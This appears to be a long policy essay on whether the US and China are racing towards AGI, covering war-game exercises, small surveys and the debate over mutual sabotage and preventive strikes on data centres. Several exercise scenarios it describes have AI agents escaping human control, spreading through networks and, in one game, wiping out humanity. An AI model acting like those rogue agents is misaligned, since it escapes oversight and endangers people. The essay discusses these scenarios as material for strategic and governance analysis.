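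Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They said most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near and thought current methods were probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a huge state project. Instead, the government was spreading AI through the economy to help China move away from low-cost exports. They argued that American companies were racing each other and using the fear of China to oppose regulation.

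In a separate 2025 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that neither public statements nor evidence about investment and resources showed that China was racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers were still moving between countries and many strong models were open-weight, conditions they would not expect in a real race.

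Most of this evidence comes from public behaviour, so it is better at ruling out an open national campaign than a secret project. But a secret project would need many of the same scarce chips and researchers that China's companies rely on, so it would be hard to build a very large one without affecting those companies.

China Brief (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion in October. It described AGI as part of China's modernisation plans, citing an industry ministry meeting in June and the State Council's AI+ plan of August. The AI+ plan links frontier models to industrial policy and sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. China Brief also argued that the state was mobilising public institutions, elite laboratories and companies together.

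This is good evidence that Beijing takes advanced AI seriously, but it does not show that AGI is the aim. The AI+ plan's targets for 2027 and 2030 concern how widely people and companies use AI. In his newsletter High Capacity, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes that officials often use the Chinese term for AGI to mean little more than "general AI". A plan from Beijing's city government that seems to promote AGI mostly offers ordinary support for compute, data and applications. The same ambiguity might explain why the Hong Kong commentary read an ordinary American order as an AGI strategy.

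Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The evidence for a Chinese AGI effort is stronger among companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said openly that he wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's leaders also talk about it. Chan treats DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions among Chinese companies, most of which care more about efficiency, robots and selling useful products.

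A company can pursue AGI without a government plan, as OpenAI did, and the state might take over or support the work once it looked promising. After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese officials met AI companies more often and announced new investment, but businesses mostly added DeepSeek's models to existing products, from WeChat to air conditioners. Xi has praised the national effort that built China's first nuclear weapons and satellite, but he has not similarly concentrated the country's AI resources.

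American Affairs warns that Americans usually measure the AI contest by frontier models, data centres and the time left until AGI, and rarely by the goals China emphasises. A low Chinese score on the American measures could mean that China is losing or that it is pursuing different goals.

On the public evidence, China probably was not making an all-out attempt to reach AGI in 2025. By October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. China's aims could change quickly, since leaders can change a goal faster than a country can build data centres. The evidence that China was racing would be much stronger if its developers stopped releasing their best models, the state concentrated chips in one or two laboratories, and researchers stopped travelling.

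### How a mistaken belief can start a race

In Washington, belief in a race grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials came to think that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first, and used chips to slow China down. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

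Suppose China was not racing to build advanced AI when American officials concluded that it was. Chinese leaders, seeing controls on their chips and calls for a huge American project, could reasonably conclude that Washington was seeking dominance. They might respond by supporting their own laboratories and hiding their work. American analysts would then find real evidence of the race they had expected.

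In a simplified version of a classic arms-race model, one government's overestimate of its rival raises spending on both sides. Suppose each government spends 10 on AI for its own reasons, plus half of what it thinks its rival spends. If both estimates are accurate, each ends up spending 20. If one government overestimates its rival's spending by 50 per cent, its own spending rises to 28, and the rival's rises to 24 even though the rival's estimate is correct. The first government may take the rival's increase as proof that it was right. If both overestimate by 50 per cent, each spends 40, and if both overestimate by 100 per cent, spending rises without limit.

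Stokes found that AGI was gaining importance in Beijing by 2026. This fits this account, but DeepSeek's success and the rapid improvement of American models could also explain the shift. American companies have strong commercial reasons to race each other whatever China does, so better intelligence about China might not slow them down.

A government can also make the opposite mistake, ignoring signs that a rival's plans have changed because it is sure the rival has no interest in AGI. To guard against both mistakes, analysts can state in advance what evidence would change their minds, and record how much of the rival's behaviour is a response to their own government's policies.

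## What officials and experts choose in exercises

Researchers have run dozens of exercises in which officials and experts receive uncertain reports about advanced AI and recommend what their government should do. Most took place in the United States, where RAND runs a series called Day After AGI. By late 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, RAND had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to about 13 players per two-hour exercise.

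### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND's exercises work. Ten to 16 players, chosen for their careers and knowledge, often act as the president's most senior national security advisers. They hear a briefing on a crisis, question an expert, discuss options that an imaginary staff has prepared, and recommend a response. In a second turn, they receive further news that RAND wrote in advance. The players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

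In the second turn of Two Moonshots, the exercise about a Chinese plan to reach AGI within twelve months, an American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. The players then have to decide whether to believe a company that would benefit if they did.

Players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first. Predd and colleagues report that those who thought so recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up their own country's, while those more concerned with safety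 were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

Advice also varied with how players defined AGI. Someone who thinks it means a system that can rapidly improve itself may believe there are only days to act, while someone who imagines a very capable office assistant may believe there are years.

These findings show which beliefs and recommendations went together, but not which came first. A player who already wanted to confront China might have adopted the idea of a first-mover advantage to justify doing so. To test this, RAND could tell half the groups that the first state to build AGI would keep its advantage for decades, tell the other half that rivals would catch up within months, and compare their advice.

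In Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the series, players favoured an assertive response to a Chinese lead. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, players did not know at first who their opponent was, because the government was struggling to identify who had launched a massive cyberattack on the United States. A week later in the game, it concluded that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer networks around the world.

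Smith and colleagues found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that wrongly blamed China might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to shut down the AI agents.

The players wanted a way to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly, but noted that most people who could do so worked for private companies. In Two Moonshots, players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 players about a pandemic that starts when an AI-designed virus escapes. The main need in these exercises was early warning.

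Players therefore asked for better information in very different crises, which is useful evidence of what governments should prepare. But asking has no downside in a game, whereas a real government might have to give up its chance to act while it waited for an answer.

RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work partly with gifts from donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who also fund work on the dangers of advanced AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

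### An experiment on uncertainty about a rival's AI

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI changes what people choose. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis game with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised an invented country, Green State, whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State.

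CSIS divided the players at random into two groups. One group knew how far Purple State used AI in its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple State had such AI but not how the state used it. Their briefings were otherwise the same.

In the first round, each player chose three measures from a list of 24. The two groups did not differ significantly in the overall pressure they put on Purple State, and both combined diplomacy with other measures. But the uninformed group seemed more inclined to test its rival. Medium-strength measures made up 60 per cent of its choices, compared with 36 per cent of the informed group's. The informed group chose the mildest measures more often.

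Purple State then attacked Green State's ally and, in the third round, Green State itself, including its satellites and bomber bases. The informed group responded with limited strikes. The uninformed group chose a more aggressive but non-nuclear response, partly to make up for what it did not know about Purple State's AI. This difference was statistically significant.

However, CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups, and only this one showed a significant difference. Six independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a difference by luck, would have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false result. The players also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have changed several answers. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more players, but it is weak evidence that uncertainty about AI makes governments more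 aggressive.

Players in both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple State, but worried that Purple State might mistake it for preparation for an attack. Some players were reluctant to attack large data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment. They feared that civilian deaths would draw both countries into a wider war.

Purple State was already using its AI, and Green State was responding to attacks on itself and its ally. The experiment is therefore more relevant to how uncertainty affects an ongoing conflict than to whether a state would start a conflict to stop a rival from reaching AGI.

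### Games in which teams race each other

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams representing governments and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the developers' finding that government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The developers have become more concerned about this over time. The finding shows that some players see force as a reasonable choice, but it doesn't establish how often real governments would use it.

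TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The teams distrusted each other and put their resources into making AI more powerful instead of safer. In the game's version of 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

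The players' decision to block chip exports is evidence of how people behave in a race, but the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, introduced the higher risk of invasion. According to TIME, the game's rules assume that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. Gruetzemacher wants players to feel how quickly things can go wrong. The disaster at the end therefore reflects the designers' assumptions more than the likely result of a real race.

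The American government has held exercises of its own. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he had started planning for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and played out possible American and Chinese moves to see how a race might unfold. The details are classified, but these exercises are probably closer to real decisions than any of the public ones, because the participants worked for the departments that would handle a crisis.

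In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the paper based on that exercise, recommends that governments immediately start assessing the most difficult scenarios, and describes its findings as preliminary.

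### Surveys about attacking a rival's AI programme

There appears to be no large, representative survey on whether people would support an attack to stop a rival's AI programme, but there have been two very small experiments. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed, describes a pilot with 42 people from the forum's Telegram channel. About half of them first had to imagine being the US president after a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly. In the scenario, China plans to give the system control of its armed forces within days or weeks and seems to be trying to delay any foreign response. No more reliable intelligence will arrive in time, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike with all available capabilities.

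Of those who read this scenario, 38 per cent authorised the strike, which would be eight people out of 21. Even if these readers were a random sample of a larger group, the true figure for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 59 per cent.

The scenario gives little reason to refuse, because the advisers agree, waiting will bring no new information, and the only alternative is to do nothing. The refusal rate is therefore surprising, although refusing is easier in an exercise, where nobody faces the consequences of what China does next. Answers might be very different if the question also offered talks or a limited cyberattack. Americans asked about military strikes in general prefer cyberattacks to conventional weapons, and their support depends heavily on how many civilians would die.

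*Mikko's Shortform* describes a similar experiment with 40 people in the United States, in which 90 per cent of conservatives and 20 per cent of liberals authorised a pre-emptive strike on China after an AI breakthrough. If half the sample read the scenario and the two political groups were equal in size, that would be nine of ten conservatives and two of ten liberals. Such a large difference would rarely occur by chance, even in groups that small. But ten people cannot represent all American conservatives, and the answers might reflect general views about China or the use of force more than views about AI.

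In the LessWrong pilot, people who had read the crisis scenario thought cooperation was more likely. For example, they put the chance that the United States and China would at some point pause AI development together at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent among those who had not read it. Mikko found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. Both conservatives and liberals in Mikko's experiment strongly preferred a joint international project to a race. Many people who would authorise a strike in a crisis may therefore also support an agreement that could prevent one.

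Larger surveys have asked about concern and spending, not about whether to attack. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, which weighted answers to represent the US population, found fairly high concern about Chinese competition in AI, even among people who knew little about the technology. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) tested how messages about an arms race affected support for investing in military AI. These surveys don't show whether people would support bombing a data centre, since someone can worry about China's progress and want more military spending without wanting an attack.

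### Why exercises cannot predict how often leaders would attack

The number of groups is a more serious limit than the number of players, because people who discuss a crisis together influence each other. Suppose six groups play a scenario and none recommends an attack. If each group had a 39 per cent chance of recommending one, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that none of the six did. Six runs therefore cannot show that an attack is unlikely, though they can reveal arguments that the organisers had not thought of.

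More runs would give a better estimate of what players do in a particular scenario, but not of how often such a crisis would arise, because organisers choose scenarios for their difficulty. Organisers may also settle questions that a real government could not. In Robot Insurgency, players learn within a week who attacked them, and in both small surveys the Chinese breakthrough is presented as a fact. Leaders who were unsure whether a breakthrough had happened might be much less willing to attack.

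Exercises with scripted events are also a poor test of negotiation. In the CSIS game, Purple State escalated whatever Green State did, so restraint could never succeed. In a game between teams, an offer can change what the other side does, but the players may have little idea how foreign leaders would respond. Most of the players in these exercises were American, and CSIS wanted more participants from other countries. Having an American play a Chinese leader can be a useful way to learn what Americans expect from Beijing, but those expectations may be wrong.

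Players also face no real consequences. They may be bolder because nobody will die and they will not lose office, or more cautious if they want to look sensible in front of colleagues. Exercises could therefore overstate or understate the risks officials would take in a real crisis.

A two-hour exercise also cannot reproduce months of study by officials, such as the work they did before the United States decided in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear plants. In January 1963, President Kennedy reportedly thought a Chinese bomb intolerable, and an exercise that stopped at that point might have predicted a war.

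## Whether an AI lead would provoke an attack

Exercises cannot show how often leaders would attack a rival's AI programme, so forecasts rest mainly on arguments about what an AI lead would be worth and what an attack could achieve. The best-known argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which predicted that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI system capable of dominating it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

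### The case for mutual sabotage

Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that built it alone would threaten its rivals, because the state could use the system to dominate them or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. In their view, rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert interference to open attacks on data centres, and a government that expected this would not make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

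Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM. They want governments to make it safer by telling each other how they would escalate, being more open about what happens inside data centres and placing them far from cities.

The argument depends on four claims: that a lead in AI could bring decisive power, that rivals would see it coming, that sabotage would work, and that the threat of sabotage would deter the leader. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated the odds of a similar chain of claims (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would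 delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold.

These are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. If each were ten points lower, the result would be 15 per cent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 per cent. Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the confrontation would continue after two in five attacks.

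### Would a lead bring decisive power?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others with better drones or a cyberweapon that crippled a country's infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome nuclear deterrence too, for example by using AI to locate every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher. They compare its advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. Hendrycks and Khoja add that speed of invention would matter more than any single weapon, because the leader could keep fielding new weapons faster than its rivals could respond.

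Delaney and Peter Wildeford had objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If the leader is six months ahead and automation makes its research ten times faster, then by the time the follower automates its own research six months later, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. The lead measured in calendar time is still six months.

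The tenfold speed is an invented figure, and experiments or chip shortages might slow research. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have written about AI speeding up its own development. However, those companies benefit when investors believe this.

Fearon doubts that even a very large lead would undo nuclear deterrence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he compares great-power wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill decided who won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has been unable to make it give up its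 weapons. Fearon argues that even a country made much richer by AGI would gain no great military advantage over a nuclear opponent.

Fearon does expect AGI to bring smaller gains. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AGI might help a state take territory that its opponent does not consider vital. China could use it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would usually favour the defender, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground.

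Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon's essay contains a partial answer. If analysts credit AGI with any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

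Fearon's argument is strong against particular schemes, such as finding every submarine, but weaker against weapons nobody has thought of. A leader considering an attack would still have to weigh that unknown danger against the well-understood danger of nuclear retaliation.

A technical lead also takes time to turn into power. In his report for CNAS, Stokes describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the information people receive, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects that follow. A state that reached AGI first could therefore end up weaker if it lost control of the system or if political upheaval divided its society.

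Fearon gives the example of an AI with brilliant ideas for drone swarms. A state would still have to build the factories, and its armed forces would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, while people and departments disagree about what they want. He thinks the most important military gains may go to whichever state uses AGI to make its arms industry far more efficient. That would depend more on politics and organisation than on the AI.

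The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from economic history that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through many industries, even if other countries led in the newest industries. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly recommends that the United States prepare for a long effort to spread AI through its economy instead of a short race to AGI.

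History may be a poor guide here because people had to learn to use earlier technologies, while a superintelligent AI might do much of the learning itself. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects military procurement and caution to slow the adoption of AI, but thinks competition will make delay too damaging. Building factories and testing weapons still takes time. The longer a state needs to turn its lead into military power, the less reason a rival has to attack at the first report of a breakthrough, because it can copy the model, build defences or wait for better evidence instead.

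### Would rivals see it coming?

MAIM requires AI to advance fast enough to frighten rivals but slowly enough for them to notice. If American AI went from today's abilities to superintelligence within days, China might learn of it too late. If the change took decades, China could probably keep up and would have little to fear. If it took months or years, China would have both a reason to act and time to do so.

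Arnold's doubts about whether states can observe each other's progress apply here too. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, so they might see an American laboratory's results and still not take them seriously. Delaney also argues that predicting the effects of a new technology is much harder than spying on its development.

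In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that AI will improve in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, and he expects no single moment for a rival to watch for. AI might bring large gains in some fields while biology and strategic decisions remain difficult because they depend on many interacting causes. Neither country would then face a rival that had suddenly become superior in everything. Gradual progress gives leaders less reason to panic, but it also gives no clear signal to a government that intends to attack before it is too late.

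Mazarr accepts that leaders who expect a sudden change might behave as MAIM predicts, even if the change turns out to be gradual. He sees little sign of this so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a long competition in which adoption matters as much as having the best model.

### Would sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is easy to disrupt because its data centres are large, its laboratories are poorly protected, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres, laboratories and chip supplies would take time and money that the leader needs for research. Iran's strikes in the Gulf in 2026 confirmed that data centres are vulnerable, though they came in a war that had already begun.

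Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed the MAIM proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). According to Mazarr, they did not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and his critics may both be right, since damaging one data centre is much easier than stopping a national programme. Suppose a country has 100 data centres of equal size and is using half of them for a four-month training run. As the run begins, an attack destroys 60 of the centres. If the government moves the training to the remaining 40, it takes five months instead of four. If the run had been using all 100, it would take ten months, and Delaney would count the six-month delay as a success for the attacker. A country that normally uses much of its compute to serve customers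 therefore has a large reserve for training, provided that the surviving sites can work together and the public accepts the loss of those services.

The leader could also rebuild, so a rival that wanted a lasting delay might have to attack repeatedly and risk war each time. Delaney considers whether the United States could continue its work underground or at widely scattered sites. This would be slow and expensive, so China's attacks might help it catch up even if they did little direct damage. A government that suspected a rival of tampering with its models might also not trust them for military use, which could delay it further.

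### Would the threat deter the leader?

A government loses its programme if it gives in to a threat of sabotage, or if it ignores the threat and the sabotage succeeds. It may therefore think it has nothing to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute versions of this objection to Rehman and colleagues and to David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to the leader, an attempt to build it costs 10, and sabotage would stop 80 per cent of attempts. An attempt is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, and the leader goes ahead. To deter it, rivals would have to stop more than 90 per cent of attempts or cause further harm. If successful sabotage also did 20 in damage to the leader's civilian economy, an attempt would be worth 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6. But the more harm the sabotage does, the more likely the leader is to retaliate.

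Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent every attempt. The leader would have to spend heavily on protection, and would learn from limited sabotage to expect worse attacks. It might then choose a less dangerous method than fully automated research. If it continued anyway, its rivals would know what it intended. These effects are plausible, but by then the rivals would already be attacking the leader's programme, so the threat alone would have failed to deter it.

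The saboteur also has reasons to hesitate. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. AI data centres are so important to the economy and the armed forces that an attack on them might seem more serious than the attacker intended. The United States could further discourage sabotage by promising in advance to retaliate. It might also dismiss Chinese threats as bluffs, because China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences.

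Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction discouraged a first strike because the victim could always strike back, whereas MAIM requires each state to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it could not identify the saboteur.

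The comparison with Iran is not very reassuring, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Anonymous sabotage is also a poor way to communicate a demand. When a training run fails, a laboratory may blame its own engineers, and even if it suspects sabotage, it may not know whose demands to meet.

The trigger for an attack is also hard to define. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research by many AI systems as a red line. Delaney points out that automation is a matter of degree, so the leader could approach the line in steps too small to justify a war. If AI did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research in spring, 70 per cent in summer and 80 per cent in autumn, a rival would struggle to explain why it attacked in autumn rather than summer.

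Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still work. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a state that attacks a power grid knows that it is committing a hostile act, whereas a company that automates a little more of its research may not realise that a foreign government sees this as a threat.

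Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Mazarr, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so the rival would have a reason to act early, on weaker evidence.

Reassurance might make an attack less tempting. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block the creation of models without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would limit itself in this way, and he finds it hard to see how any promise made now could bind a state that later became dominant, which is the commitment problem again. China might also find some comfort in the possibility that, even if the United States could be sure of defeating it, American losses in the war would outweigh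 the gains.

### How likely is a preventive war?

Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive war unlikely, but thought a state would be more likely to start one to keep its AGI monopoly than to stop another state from gaining one. They assumed that rapid AI progress would continue and asked what it would mean for international stability. Their paper, which also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI. It then uses three scenarios to trace how those pressures might lead to war.

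Delaney's figures imply a 42 per cent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. This need not contradict the earlier estimate, because Delaney includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which might never lead to war, and considers what China would do if the United States tried to build superintelligence alone. A government that accepts both estimates should worry more about damaging sabotage than about open war.

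Bargaining theory and the decision rule for acting under uncertainty suggest why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more willing to attack. Suppose an attack would cause the attacker a loss of 40 and have an even chance of preventing a loss of 100. The attacker would need to be at least 80 per cent sure of the danger. A state that has already built AGI knows that it is possible and what the final stages look like, so it might be 90 per cent sure that its rival is close. A state watching the world's first AGI project might be only 30 per cent sure. AGI could also make an attack more effective. If it raised the chance of success to 80 per cent, its owner would need to be only 50 per cent sure.

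However, a state facing a rival's monopoly may fear for its survival, while a state about to lose its own monopoly may only face a return to equality. The United States was in the second position, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly.

Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. MAIM predicts the most danger when one country is on the verge of AGI. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger of war may be greater once one country has it, because that country may attack the other to stay ahead. Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

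According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the paper concludes that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter also described a dilemma for policy advisers, who may make an attack more likely by explaining to leaders how much AI could change the world.

Rendall and colleagues agree that disbelief can reduce the risk of preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders who dismiss it as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that appears harmless.

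However, disbelief in superintelligence is unreliable protection. Leaders who dismiss it may neglect the danger of losing control of it, which Rendall and colleagues consider one of the three main risks of an AI race, along with war and being overtaken. Leaders' beliefs can also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at an accelerating rate. Leaders might then risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. If they had ignored the subject until then, they would have no agreements or experience to guide them.

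Brundage thinks that the usual reasons to expect restraint are weaker for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop nuclear doctrines, diplomatic contacts and ways to build confidence, whereas the AI balance could change within weeks or months. A conflict could also begin over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that an attacker could more easily justify striking American data centres if it were already fighting the United States over Taiwan.

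Russia may have a stronger reason to attack than China, because it is far behind in AI and has less hope of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer open preventive war if it could no longer sabotage the leaders' work or steal their models. Most of the analysis concerns the United States and China, so it may underestimate the danger from nuclear powers that cannot compete in AI.

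People who want to race often assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if this is true, the race is extremely dangerous, because rivals who put their survival first would have a strong reason to stop the leader by force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States build a large lead and use part of it for safety when necessary. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war first. If Fearon is right that the military advantage would be limited, an attack is less likely, but there is also less reason to race.

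### What governments could do about the risk

The proposed policies differ sharply on whether a government should protect its own AI programme from attack. MAIM works only if each side's data centres remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI laboratories, so that rivals can see what the laboratories are doing. Another part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy calls for strict protection of trained models against theft by terrorists and criminals. The two are hard to reconcile, because a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can easily enter may also be open to other intruders.

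The Rideout strategy relies on resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute much of the danger to the belief that the first state with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. China has less reason to attack American AI if an attack would achieve little. Being able to counter new Chinese weapons would also give the United States less reason to panic when China moves ahead. But China may see better-protected data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance.

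Mazarr calls his own strategy Resilient Equilibrium. He agrees with Frelinger and Mueller about resilience and would extend it to power grids, emergency services and the rest of society. Under his strategy, the United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he adds better intelligence and continued investment to avoid falling far behind. He worries less about one country suddenly becoming dominant than about a growing number of separate dangers that bombing a rival's data centres would not remove, such as AI-designed diseases and systems outside human control.

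One weakness of Mazarr's strategy is that it asks the United States to hide and disperse its own AI systems while learning as much as possible about China's. If both countries did this, each would find it harder to judge the other's progress. The promise not to attack would also be hardest to keep if one country pulled far ahead, which is when it would matter most.

Stokes would keep open the option that Mazarr wants both countries to give up. One of his nine recommendations in August 2026 was that officials rehearse "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI programme. He says that if China unexpectedly came close to AGI, officials should study measures including diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and preventive strikes on Chinese data centres, and would have to consider the risk of a general war. Headlines presented the recommendation as a call to consider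 military strikes. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, responded that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be reckless.

Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies, and programmes to soften the effects of AGI on society. He expects competition and some coordination to continue together, and thinks governments will have to manage the tension between them.

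An exercise does not commit anyone to an attack, and it might show officials that they could never obtain enough evidence to justify one. It would be more informative if the players could also choose to negotiate or do nothing, and if their intelligence reports were as uncertain as real ones. But if China learned of the exercise, it might conclude that the United States was planning a strike.

Delaney recommends work that would be useful whichever policy a government chose. Research on verification would make an agreement to limit AI easier to enforce. Research on keeping advanced AI under control would shorten any pause the two countries had to negotiate.

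## What Washington and Beijing have done so far

Washington has tried to slow China's AI progress by restricting its access to chips, and in 2026 the two governments began to negotiate over AI. These actions are some evidence of how each government judges the gap in AI between them, but most have more than one plausible motive.

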